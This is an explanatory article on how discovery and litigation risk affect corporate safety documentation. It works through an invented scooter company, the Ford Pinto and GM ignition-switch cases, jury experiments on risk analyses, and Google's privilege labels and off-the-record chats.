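# How the risk of lawsuits affects what technology companies write down about safety

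## How lawsuits reach a company's internal documents

In the United States, a person who sues a company can make it hand over its emails, chats, test results and studies. This happens during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must produce relevant documents and answer questions under oath, usually long before any trial. Much of what the public has learned about what cigarette, asbestos and opioid manufacturers knew came from discovery.

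The same power means that a company's safety documentation (studies, test results, incident reports, risk assessments and the messages about them) can become the main evidence against it, a risk called discovery exposure. Discovery exposure may have a chilling effect, in which employees study and record fewer risks because they fear how the results could be used in a lawsuit, even though the work is lawful and useful. Judging whether this happens requires some understanding of how the law treats a single document.

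### One memo, from the test bench to the jury

Larkfield, an invented company, sells electric scooters with a software-controlled charger. In March an engineer, Dana Ortiz, charges forty battery packs overnight in a hot room, and three overheat. She sends her manager two pages with the results, a guess at the cause, and a proposal to have the software stop charging earlier. She also writes, "if we ship it like this, somebody's garage burns down." In September, a fire of the kind she warned about destroys a garage.

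Larkfield's first obligation is to keep the memo. The article *Rule 37(e)* (2015), in the journal *Judicature*, explains that the duty to preserve evidence begins when litigation is pending or reasonably foreseeable. A letter from the homeowner's lawyer would plainly trigger that duty, and news of the fire might too. Larkfield's lawyers then issue a litigation hold, which instructs employees to keep anything relevant and switch off automatic deletion. If the mail system had routinely deleted everything older than ninety days, the memo would have been deleted in June. The homeowner would have no grounds to complain about the loss unless some other law required Larkfield to keep the memo.

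Suppose instead that the memo survived until September and disappeared in October. That is spoliation: destroying, or failing to keep, evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. For electronic records in federal court the consequences come from Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force in its present form since December 2015. A judge works through it roughly in this order:

1. Larkfield must have lost the memo because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and no other source can restore or replace it. If a copy turns up on Ortiz's laptop, Rule 37(e) offers no remedy, even if someone tried to destroy the original.
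2. If the loss harms the homeowner's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice." These can be heavy. The judge may treat a disputed fact as established, bar Larkfield from raising a defence, or let the jury hear about the missing memo.
3. If Larkfield acted with "intent to deprive" the homeowner of the memo's use in the lawsuit, the judge may presume that it was unfavourable, instruct jurors that they may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against Larkfield. This step requires no separate proof of harm.

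Before 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed the adverse presumption for mere negligence. Allman (2020), reviewing the amended rule, says courts can impose the harsh measures only on a showing of intent. A company that loses its chats through carelessness is therefore in a much better position than one found to have deleted them on purpose, though the two can look alike from the outside. The rule covers only electronic information, so a shredded printout of an electronic memo falls under older law, which is stricter in some courts.

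The homeowner's lawyers can request the memo without knowing it exists, by asking for all documents about overheating batteries. *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* entitles them to any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends on the money at stake, the importance of the issues, each side's access to the information, and whether the burden of producing the documents outweighs the likely benefit. The rule can cover material that a judge would never admit at trial.

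Larkfield's lawyers search for documents, read them, and pick out any they may withhold as privileged because they involve confidential legal advice. They must describe each withheld item well enough for the other side to assess the claim, without revealing its contents. They usually do this in a privilege log, essentially a spreadsheet of authors, recipients, dates and reasons for withholding. The federal rules do not mandate logs, but logs remain the primary way to meet the requirement, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025). Amendments that the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) adopted, in force since 1 December 2025, make the parties state at the outset how and when they will describe what they withhold. Larkfield produces Ortiz's memo because an engineer wrote it to a manager for engineering reasons. Copying in the general counsel would not by itself have made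 it privileged.

Suppose that, among many thousands of files, Larkfield also hands over by mistake a second copy with an in-house lawyer's comments in the margin. It can demand that copy back, which is called a clawback. The homeowner's lawyers keep the clean copy but must return, destroy or set aside the annotated one while the judge decides whether Larkfield's claim is valid.

The public has not yet seen the memo, because courts commonly issue protective orders that keep produced documents confidential. That changes when a party files the memo with a motion or shows it at trial, because court records are open by default. If it is sealed, the homeowner or a newspaper can ask the judge to unseal it, and Larkfield must then justify keeping it secret. If the case settles before the memo is filed or shown at trial, the public may never see it.

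If the case goes to trial, the hearsay rule will not keep the memo out, because an employee's statement about a matter within the employee's job counts as the company's own when an opponent offers it. The homeowner's lawyers will already have questioned Ortiz under oath, and at trial they will show the sentence about the garage on a screen.

### Why the memo matters, in both directions

The memo shows that Larkfield knew of a risk, which matters in different ways to different claims. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and the memo shows that Larkfield could foresee the fire and had a cheap fix available. A deception claim rests on a difference between what a company told customers and what it knew, and the memo shows that Larkfield had reason to doubt the words "safe to charge overnight" on the box. Punitive damages are meant to punish rather than compensate. Most states reserve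 them for something worse than carelessness, often conscious disregard of a known danger, and the memo might be most of the evidence for such a claim.

But the same two pages also show that the company tested its product, found a fault and proposed a repair. If the manager answered within the week and the new software went out in April, Larkfield will want the jury to read the memo, because it is the company's best evidence that it took care. If nobody answered, the memo will ruin Larkfield's defense. When Ortiz books the hot room in March, nobody knows whether the memo will help or hurt the company, and that uncertainty is the reason for the expected-cost calculation for which Ford and General Motors became the standard examples.

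Larkfield could still have been liable if it had skipped the test. Negligence covers what a reasonable company *should* have known, so the homeowner could argue that failing to run the test was itself careless. Courts also sometimes treat wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding knowledge of a fact, as equivalent to knowing it. Under the Supreme Court's test, from the 2011 patent case Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who writes "cancel the hot-room test, we know what it will show" comes close to meeting both conditions, while a company that never thought about hot rooms meets neither. Much ordinary corporate behaviour, such as not funding a study, falls between these two, and a plaintiff will struggle to prove wilful blindness in those cases.

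### What lawyers can keep out of evidence

Attorney-client privilege lets a person withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. The party claiming the privilege must prove that it applies. The leading case for companies involved Upjohn, a drug manufacturer. In January 1976, its accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary had made payments for the benefit of government officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, sent a confidential questionnaire to managers abroad and, with outside lawyers, interviewed dozens of employees. The company voluntarily submitted a report on the payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission and gave a copy to the Internal Revenue Service. The IRS immediately opened an investigation and demanded the questionnaires and interview notes.

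A federal appeals court held that attorney-client privilege covered only a company's "control group," the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. It feared that a broader privilege would encourage top managers to ignore unpleasant facts and would spread a "zone of silence" over corporate affairs. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the control-group test in *Upjohn v. U.S.* (1981). It reasoned that middle-level and junior employees can get a company into serious legal trouble and are often the ones who know what happened, so a lawyer who cannot hear from them in confidence cannot advise the company. The Court also said that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all," and it found the test too unpredictable.

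The government had argued that fear of liability gave companies enough incentive to consult lawyers. The Court answered in a footnote that "the depth and quality" of compliance investigations would suffer without the privilege. It supported this claim about a chilling effect with reasoning but no data, and the appeals court had no data for its opposite worry either.

The Court limited the privilege to communications, leaving the underlying facts open. The IRS could still question the same employees about the payments, and had already interviewed about 25 of them. At Larkfield, if the general counsel asks Ortiz after the fire for a confidential account in order to advise on liability, her answer is privileged. Attaching her March memo to that answer does not make the memo privileged, and she must still testify about what the batteries did.

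Work-product protection is a separate rule that covers material prepared because a lawsuit is expected, whether or not it records a conversation with a client. According to an official note in the U.S. Code (2011), the other side can still obtain trial-preparation materials by showing that it needs them. It must also show that it cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. A lawyer's own thinking has stronger protection. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court held that need and hardship alone would not force disclosure of interview notes that revealed how the lawyers evaluated the case.

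Ortiz ran her test before any dispute arose, so work-product protection does not cover it. If Larkfield's lawyers hire a laboratory in October to repeat the same test for the defence, the new results probably qualify, because lawyers requested them for the case. In U.S. v. Heppner, according to EDRM, an electronic-discovery organisation, Judge Rakoff held that AI-generated documents were neither privileged nor work product, partly because no lawyer had directed their creation.

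The crime-fraud exception removes attorney-client privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025) sets out the local test. The party challenging the privilege must show probable cause that the client consulted a lawyer for help in committing a crime or fraud, and that someone misused the lawyer's services. Some courts require the stronger showing that this is more likely than not. Some also extend the exception to other "misconduct fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system," a phrase loose enough that judges reviewing the same Meta documents have reached opposite results.

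### Careful writing and destroying evidence

Lawyers routinely coach employees on what to write. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice (2026), two business groups, collect examples in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States*, filed in support of Meta. They cite guidance from the Association of Corporate Counsel on avoiding the internal "document from hell" by marking opinions as opinions and leaving out legal conclusions such as "this is negligence," even in notes. The brief is advocacy, but the practice it describes is common and lawful. A lawyer could properly have told Ortiz in March to give the failure rate and leave out the garage.

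In October 2001, the Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into Enron, a client of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that later collapsed. Andersen's managers and an in-house lawyer reminded staff to follow the firm's document retention policy, and staff destroyed large numbers of documents. The lawyer also suggested deleting words from a draft memo that implied an Enron press release was misleading. A jury convicted the firm of witness tampering, apparently because of that suggested edit alone, according to Hasnas's *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had not required jurors to find that anyone was conscious of doing wrong or had a particular proceeding in mind. The Court said that telling employees to follow a valid retention policy is not wrongful "under ordinary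 circumstances," as quoted in the Corporate Counsel Business Journal.

Hasnas explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it a crime, punishable by up to twenty years in prison, to destroy, alter or falsify a record with intent to impede a federal investigation, even one the person only anticipates.

A company may decide what to record, how carefully to word it and how long to keep it. Once it expects a lawsuit or investigation, it must preserve the relevant records it already has. It can still word new documents cautiously, provided they are not false. A Los Angeles judge similarly ruled in January 2026 that a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it stays privileged as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice quote the ruling.

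### Four ways to leave less behind

That leaves a company many lawful choices. If Larkfield wants a jury to see fewer documents like Ortiz's, it has four options.

- It can write less, or more vaguely. Ortiz telephones her manager, or reports "thermal behaviour outside the expected range." The next engineer to open the file learns less too.
- It can keep records for less time, which is lawful until the duty to preserve begins.
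- It can send the analysis through lawyers. The general counsel commissions the hot-room test and receives the results. Mondaq's *The Attorney-Client Privilege Post-2025 Federal Rules Amendments* advises litigants to safeguard the privilege of internal investigations "from their inception." The claim holds only if legal advice is a genuine purpose, and it weakens as the results circulate, so the people who could fix the charger may never see them.
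- It can leave the research undone.

Not running the test is the most drastic of the four, because under Upjohn, privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. After a phone call, a deletion or a privileged report, Ortiz still knows that three packs overheated, and a lawyer can ask her about it under oath. If she never ran the test, she has no result to testify about. All four have innocent explanations, such as clearer prose, storage costs, a real need for legal advice or a tight budget, so the behaviour alone does not prove that fear of lawsuits was the motive.

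### Leaks, regulators and courts abroad

Documents can also become public through leaks. An employee chooses which documents to give a reporter, without a relevance test, privilege review or judge. Restricting who can open a folder helps against leaks but does almost nothing against discovery, since the company's lawyers must search restricted folders too. Routing a study through counsel helps in court but does little to stop an employee from photographing it. Vague writing and quick deletion protect against both leaks and discovery, so they are poor evidence of which threat a company had in mind. Fear of bad publicity is a third motive, and it can affect what companies write even when nobody expects a leak or a lawsuit. In practice the three motives overlap, because a damaging leak often leads to lawsuits.

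Regulators can demand a company's documents without first suing it. The IRS did this with a summons to Upjohn, and the Securities and Exchange Commission did it with subpoenas to Enron and Andersen. Privilege and work-product protection apply to such demands much as they do in a lawsuit.

Discovery is generally narrower outside the United States. In England, parties normally disclose the documents they rely on and those that hurt their own case or help the other side's, but lawyers do not routinely question witnesses under oath before trial, and judges decide nearly all civil cases without a jury. German courts can order a party to produce particular documents, but parties have no general duty to disclose their files. The European Union is moving some way towards the American approach. Under its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December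 2026, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. For a company that sells worldwide, the American rule still tends to matter most, because a US court can generally order a party to produce documents under its control wherever it keeps them.

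## Ford and General Motors: why having studied a risk can cost a company

### The Pinto memo

In 1973 two Ford employees, E. F. Grush and C. S. Saunby, estimated the benefit of redesigning fuel systems so that fewer vehicles leaked and burned after a crash. They expected the change to prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. They valued a death at $200,000, an injury at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700, for a total of $49.6 million. They put the cost at $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or $137.5 million, almost three times the estimated benefit. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reprints the calculation.

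Whether the redesign was worth its cost depends heavily on the $200,000 Ford assigned to each death. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits would have equaled the cost if Ford had valued a death at about $690,000. Viscusi, an economist, thinks Ford's value was far too low because it roughly matches the income a family loses when someone dies. Economists prefer to look at how much money people accept for taking a small risk of death. If 10,000 workers each get an extra $910 a year for a one-in-10,000 chance of being killed, the group receives $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation was using that figure, called the value of a statistical life, when Viscusi wrote. Ford's $200,000 would have been worth about $1 million by then.

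The magazine *Mother Jones* made the memo famous in 1977. In the popular version, which the consumer group Center for Auto Safety repeats, Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than fixing the fuel tank of the Pinto, its small car. The law professor Gary Schwartz disputed this story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. According to Overlawyered, a blog critical of American litigation, Schwartz found that the memo concerned fires after rollovers in American cars in general, while the Pinto's notorious weakness was in rear-end crashes. Ford wrote the memo for federal regulators who were considering a fuel-system rule, and it did not estimate the cost of lawsuits. Schwartz also traced the $200,000 to the regulators' own publications, whereas Viscusi attributes it to court awards.

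The dates also count against the popular version, because a 1973 memo cannot have guided the design of the Pinto in the best-known lawsuit. Ford built that car in October 1971, and it burned in May 1972.

### What the Grimshaw jury saw

That lawsuit was *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* Lilly Gray's Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at somewhere between 28 and 37 miles per hour. Gray died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe disfigurement. A jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the result in 1981.

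Viscusi writes that the plaintiffs used the 1973 analysis in court, but the appeals court relied on older and more damaging evidence to describe what Ford's managers knew. When Ford crash-tested Pinto prototypes, the fuel tanks punctured at 21 miles per hour. The same testing programme showed that a rubber bladder inside the tank prevented leaks at that speed, and that placing the tank above the axle prevented them even at 31. Exhibit 125, a report that Ford engineers presented to senior managers in April 1971, recommended delaying bladders or protective "flak suits," at $4 to $8 a car, from 1974 to 1976 to save $20.9 million. The court thought jurors could reasonably infer that management knew of a cheap fix and delayed it for profit.

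Schwartz's correction shows that people have cited the wrong document, but the underlying problem for companies remains. The jury did see a written comparison of safety against cost, and it covered the hazard and period at issue in the case. But the jury punished Ford for knowing about the danger and putting off the repair. Having no written records would not have saved Ford, because Harley Copp, the former executive in charge of the crash tests, testified that top management had approved the car knowing that its tank could rupture at low speed.

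Plaintiffs can also use a damaging document in more than one lawsuit. The same plan to save $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 appeared in a Georgia case over a fatal fire in a Ford Mustang II. The jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages.

General Motors had a similar experience with a 1973 memo by an engineer, Edward Ivey, who also valued a death at $200,000. Ivey calculated that preventing all fuel-fed fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car, and wrote that "a human fatality is really beyond value, subjectively." The memo figured in a $101 million punitive award in Georgia in 1993, and again in a 1999 Los Angeles case over burns to six people in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs in Los Angeles said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car, and the jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The trial judge later reduced that to about $1.1 billion.

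Viscusi lists eleven punitive awards of at least $100 million in American motor-vehicle injury cases, and in five of them the company's own risk analysis was prominent. Because Viscusi chose the cases for the size of the award, the list leaves out suits that a company's safety studies helped it win, and accidents that never happened because a study led to a repair. The amounts are what juries awarded, which can be much more than companies end up paying.

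### Asking mock jurors

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested how jurors would treat the same company if it had or had not analyzed the risk, a comparison real verdicts cannot provide. The participants, 489 adults eligible for jury service, read about a carmaker that could have redesigned a dangerous electrical system for $400 a car, or $40 million in total. The redesign would have prevented an expected ten deaths, at a cost of $4 million per death prevented. The company kept the old design until after the accident, and courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. Each group read a different version of the case, with standard jury instructions, and participants said whether they would add punitive damages and how much.

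A follow-up, which Viscusi (2002) published with further work on jury instructions, had 206 participants and changed how the company explained itself.

| What the carmaker had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it believed the risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
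| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure at the time | No lower | $10 million |
| Follow-up: a staff engineer's analysis that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Follow-up: analysis, plus an explanation that similar studies had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The $10 million award is odd because the company that valued life more highly, following the government's method, received a heavier penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors took the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message. In the last row, where the company explained what its studies were for, fewer people wanted to punish it than in the group where it had done no analysis, and the median award was the same.

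In every version, the carmaker left the fault in place until someone had died. The experiments therefore measure the penalty for studying a risk and choosing not to act, since no scenario included a company that studied a risk and then fixed it. Failing to study the risk was not safe either, as 85% of participants wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis.

MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the results but questions Viscusi's explanation. Viscusi attributes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened. MacCoun points out that every participant knew about the accident, so hindsight cannot by itself explain why the groups differed. Jurors may find it more blameworthy for a company to weigh deaths against money and choose the money. That view has some basis in law, since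 punitive damages often require conscious disregard, and a written estimate of ten deaths is good evidence of it.

MacCoun also warns that experiments like these can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. The participants answered alone, without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors, and it is unclear whether deliberation would raise or lower the awards. MacCoun cites evidence that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals. But Viscusi and four colleagues found that deliberation made awards larger and more erratic, according to *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of their book. Exxon paid for part of that wider research programme, and for that reason the Supreme Court declined to rely on it in a 2008 case about the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

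Judges can reduce an award, as they did in Grimshaw. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges were less likely than mock jurors to hold mistaken beliefs about risk or to think a product should carry no risk at all. But MacCoun cites a reanalysis by the law professor Richard Lempert, who found that judges and jurors showed roughly similar hindsight bias after he accounted for differences in how researchers had tested them.

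This evidence makes it plausible that a company faces a penalty for studying a risk and leaving it alone, but it doesn't show how large the penalty is. Both experiments are Viscusi's own, and the follow-up suggests that much depends on how well the company's lawyers explain the analysis.

### General Motors and the missing notes

Viscusi believes carmakers learned from these verdicts and stopped doing such analyses. He found no recent examples, and GM's 315-page inquiry into its faulty ignition switches mentions none. He calls the connection with litigation a reasonable hypothesis but acknowledges that the cause is unknown. The absence of published analyses is weak evidence, because a company that still did them would have good reason to keep them private. The GM inquiry provides more direct evidence, because it includes employees' explanations of why they wrote nothing down.

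The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small GM cars could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine and could keep the airbags from inflating. In 2004 a Cobalt stalled on GM's test track after the driver's knee brushed the key fob, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM began its recall ten years later and at first counted 13 deaths, but by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims. GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate. His team interviewed 230 employees and reviewed 41 million documents, Michigan Public (2014) reported.

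Some of those employees told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. The World Socialist Web Site (2014) and Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* both quote the passage. Valukas looked for an instruction behind this belief but found none, and he compared it to an urban myth that employees had passed to one another for years. This is good evidence that some people recorded less because of what they thought lawyers wanted, but not that the lawyers asked for it. GM's lawyers also had to consider regulators as well as plaintiffs.

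Viscusi describes a GM document, attached to a 2014 settlement with regulators, that told staff to confine reports to "engineering results, facts, and judgments." The words to avoid included "deathtrap," "Titanic," "you're toast" and "Corvair-like," after a Chevrolet with a notorious safety record. Google later gave its employees a word list of its own. Engineers can easily do without phrases like "you're toast," but GM's list also included "defect," "safety," "serious" and "problem." A carmaker must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, within five days of deciding that a car has a safety-related defect. Employees who avoid the words "safety" and "defect" will find it harder to raise the question of whether a car has one.

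A second GM document, for employees who drove company cars, also shows a fear of lawsuits. It discouraged comments such as "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen," on the ground that they do not help to identify or solve problems. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) describes how GM kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin about the switch because of how regulators might react. A lawyer reviewing either document could have been thinking of both lawsuits and regulators, so it is impossible to tell from the word lists how much of the caution was due to lawsuits.

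### Did the missing notes delay the recall?

The evidence does not show that they did. Valukas mainly blamed a misunderstanding. Engineers treated stalling as an inconvenience to customers, and for years they did not realise that a switch in the wrong position could also disable the airbags. According to CNNMoney, a 2007 police report on a fatal crash suggested the connection, but it sat in GM's files until 2014 without the lawyers and engineers on the airbag cases learning of it.

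Another record was misleading because Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved a better version in 2006 without changing the part number. Anyone comparing older and newer cars on paper could not see the difference. DeGiorgio said he did not remember ordering the change. The explanation came from a lawsuit, when an investigator working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took two switches apart and compared them. GM had failed to do this in years of inquiries, a point Murphy (2014) raised with its chief executive at a congressional hearing in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Tim Murphy*.

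The lack of notes may still have done harm. The problem passed through a long series of committees, and Valukas found the identity of any real decision-maker "impenetrable." Minutes recording who had to do what, and by when, might have shortened the delay. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody can test it without the notes that employees did not take.

The inquiry's main finding is also disputed. In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) called the report a corporate defence against criminal charges and said it omitted documents showing that senior managers did consider stalling to be a safety defect. If that is true, GM's preference for mild words looks more like concealment than clumsy legal caution.

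GM dismissed 15 employees, added 35 safety investigators and started a programme called Speak Up for Safety. It also required its lawyers to share more information with the rest of the company, according to Automotive Fleet's *GM CEO Updates Senate Subcommittee About Recall*. This requirement addressed a failure in the legal department, where lawyers had been settling claims over the switch, one for $5 million, while the company's top lawyer did not know about the Cobalt lawsuits until January 2014.

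### When a company gains by recording a risk

A company weighing up whether to study a risk and write down the result could set out the choice like this. The record pays if

**value of earlier repair + value of proof of care > chance of a suit × chance of disclosure × added loss**

The added loss is what the company pays because a jury sees the document, beyond what it would have paid anyway.

At Larkfield, the invented scooter company, Dana Ortiz wants to test the batteries. The numbers here are also invented. If the test reveals a fault and managers fix it, Larkfield avoids $6 million in later recalls and claims, and the record of its prompt repair is worth another $1 million as proof of care. There is a 50% chance that managers will act, so the expected benefits are $3 million and $0.5 million, or $3.5 million in total. If managers do nothing, there is a 20% chance of a serious lawsuit,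 which makes the overall chance 10%. The memo has an 80% chance of coming out in that lawsuit, where it would add $25 million to the loss. The memo's expected cost is therefore 10% × 80% × $25 million, or $2 million, so Larkfield is $1.5 million better off with the memo.

| Assumption changed (all figures invented) | Expected benefit | Expected cost of disclosure | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.5m | 10% × 80% × $25m = $2m | Gains $1.5m |
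| The memo adds $100m to the loss | $3.5m | 10% × 80% × $100m = $8m | Loses $4.5m |
| Managers have a 10% chance of acting | $0.7m | 18% × 80% × $25m = $3.6m | Loses $2.9m |
| Managers have a 90% chance of acting | $6.3m | 2% × 80% × $25m = $0.4m | Gains $5.9m |
| The memo has a 10% chance of disclosure | $3.5m | 10% × 10% × $25m = $0.25m | Gains $3.25m |

With the other assumptions unchanged, the memo stops being worth writing when the added loss passes about $44 million. Ford paid Grimshaw $3.5 million in punitive damages, and in Viscusi's first experiment an analysis raised the median award by between $2.5 million and $9 million, all well below that threshold. But the Malibu jury awarded $4.8 billion. A general counsel who thinks of the Malibu verdict will advise against the memo, while one who thinks of what Ford finally paid Grimshaw may well approve it. If the same memo can be used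 in several lawsuits, as Ivey's was, the added loss grows with each one.

The answer also reverses if the chance that managers will act falls below about 36%. Larkfield controls this assumption, which matters twice because a repair creates the benefit and also prevents most of the lawsuits. A company that usually fixes the problems it finds has little to fear from its own records, but one that rarely fixes them would save money by not looking, even though its customers most need someone to look.

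Lowering the chance of disclosure helps too. Viscusi proposes a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. To qualify, the company would have to use the government's cost-benefit method and the government's value of a statistical life. If a safety feature failed the cost-benefit test, the company could show the analysis to a jury, but the plaintiff could not introduce it. If the feature passed and the company still left it out, the company would lose this protection.

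Sending the test through lawyers also makes disclosure less likely. But if keeping the result from engineers cut the chance of a repair from 50% to 30%, Larkfield's gain in the last row would fall from $3.25 million to $1.75 million, barely more than it gains by testing openly.

GM's figures show how much money an early repair can save. In 2005 an engineering manager estimated that a better switch would cost 90 cents a car plus $400,000 for machinery. That comes to less than $3 million for all 2.6 million cars that GM eventually recalled. By 2007 GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. Its recalls in 2014, which also covered many other faults, cost $4.1 billion.

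The calculation includes only the company's money. It counts a burned garage only if Larkfield has to pay for the damage, so a choice that is profitable for Larkfield can still be bad for its customers. The calculation also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but an engineer like Ortiz usually decides whether to write something down. She would have to defend her words under oath, and she would probably get no credit for a fire that never happened. According to Valukas, GM employees stopped taking notes because of a rumour, and there is no sign that anyone had worked out whether this benefited the company.

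## Google: privilege labels, disappearing chats and words to avoid

Investigators at General Motors could find no instruction behind employees' belief that lawyers disliked notes, but at Google an engineering executive, Bill Coughran, emailed one to staff on 16 September 2008. He told them that messages on Google Talk, the company's chat system, would be "off the record" by default. The email, often called the Walker memo after Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, warned that "anything you write can become subject to review in legal discovery." The Justice Department (2024) later used the passage against Google in court.

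The memo mentions two problems with discovery. Opponents can take a careless sentence out of context, and Google has to review "millions of pages of these communications" for lawsuits and regulators. Google would have to do this review even if every message were harmless. Both problems come from legal proceedings, which makes the memo unusually clear evidence of motive. It did not tell employees to hide evidence in an ongoing case, though. Hollister, who covered a later trial for The Verge, pointed out that anyone under a litigation hold was supposed to keep chats about that case "on the record."

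Three antitrust cases made these habits public. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google in August 2020 over its Android app store, and the case went to Judge James Donato in San Francisco. The Justice Department sued Google over internet search in October 2020 and over advertising technology in 2023. Judge Amit Mehta heard the search case in Washington, and Judge Leonie Brinkema heard the advertising case in Virginia. Google lost all three cases, at least in large part. The judges responded quite differently to much the same conduct.

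### Adding a lawyer to the email

Google trains employees to "Communicate with Care." The Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google and Compel Disclosure* (2022) reproduces a slide from a 2015 orientation for new employees. The slide lists three steps for a sensitive email: address it to a lawyer, mark it "Attorney-Client Privileged," and ask the lawyer a question. According to the speaker's notes, these steps would "ensure your email communication is privileged." The notes did not mention whether the employee needed legal advice, which the privilege depends on.

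Google gave similar instructions about two kinds of contract at the centre of the search case. Under one, phone makers and carriers received a share of Google's search revenue, and under the other, phone makers installed a set of Google apps in return for a licence. A training presentation from December 2016 told the staff who negotiated these contracts to include a lawyer on "any written communication" about them, label it as privileged and "request guidance." The same slide appears in a version dated 5 September 2019, six days after the Justice Department's first formal demand for information. The wording was almost three years old by then, so the demand cannot have prompted it. An earlier investigation might have, because the European Commission had been examining Google's Android contracts since April 2015.

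Employees followed the formula. In July 2019 a product manager emailed two supervisors, neither of them a lawyer, about negotiations with the phone maker LG. The manager marked the email privileged and added "Kate – please advise as needed." Kate Lee, an in-house lawyer, never replied, and the supervisors left her off their later messages, yet Google at first withheld the whole thread. Other employees were blunter about wanting the label. One director wanted someone to "put a lawyer on this thread and make it ACP," meaning attorney-client privileged. When a colleague asked to end a conversation, another employee wrote, "instead of threadkill, please copy lawyer and make it privileged thread."

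To find out how common this was, the Justice Department searched the documents it already had for phrases such as "please advise" within five words of the first names of five Google lawyers. It found 9,329 matches. The figure is hard to interpret because the search could not separate sincere requests for legal advice from those made for show. It also covered only five lawyers, while Google's privilege log listed more than a thousand.

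In its brief opposing the motion, Google (2022) accused the government of misreading three slides out of more than 4.5 million documents. It presented other slides that gave employees accurate advice. One said that marking a document privileged "does not make it so," and another said "you can't fake it." Google said the 2015 slide came from the privacy section of an orientation for a single division. It argued that the contract training made sense because in-house lawyers had drafted the new terms and would have to approve the final deals. On the emails, it said some employees had simply misunderstood the law. It added that the government had those 9,329 documents only because Google had handed them over.

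The accurate slides are good evidence against a company-wide plan to deceive, but they do not explain why a director would want to "make it ACP." Confusion about the law extended to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He once emailed a colleague who was not a lawyer about an upcoming press story, marked the message "Attorney Client Privileged" and added "Kent pls advice." Walker apparently never answered. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* says Pichai has admitted marking emails as privileged just to indicate that they were confidential. That supports Google's claim of honest error, but it also means that the label was wrong.

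### Mehta's first ruling

Google estimated that about 140,000 documents matched the government's description of emails on which a lawyer stayed silent. By March 2022 it had produced more than 111,000 of them in full and nearly 10,000 with redactions, most of them before anyone complained. It was withholding about 18,000 completely. At a hearing in April, Mehta called the practice "eyebrow raising" but doubted he could do anything about it, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising'*.

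On 12 May, Mehta refused to impose sanctions and ordered Google to review the emails again, as Bloomberg's *DOJ Loses Bid to Sanction Google for Withholding Documents* (2022) reported. Proskauer's *The Sound of Silent Attorneys*, a law firm's account based on the transcript, gives his reasons. Judges can punish some misconduct that happens before a lawsuit, such as destroying evidence. He thought this was the closest match in earlier cases to copying in lawyers to conceal business messages, but the emails still existed and Google was producing them.

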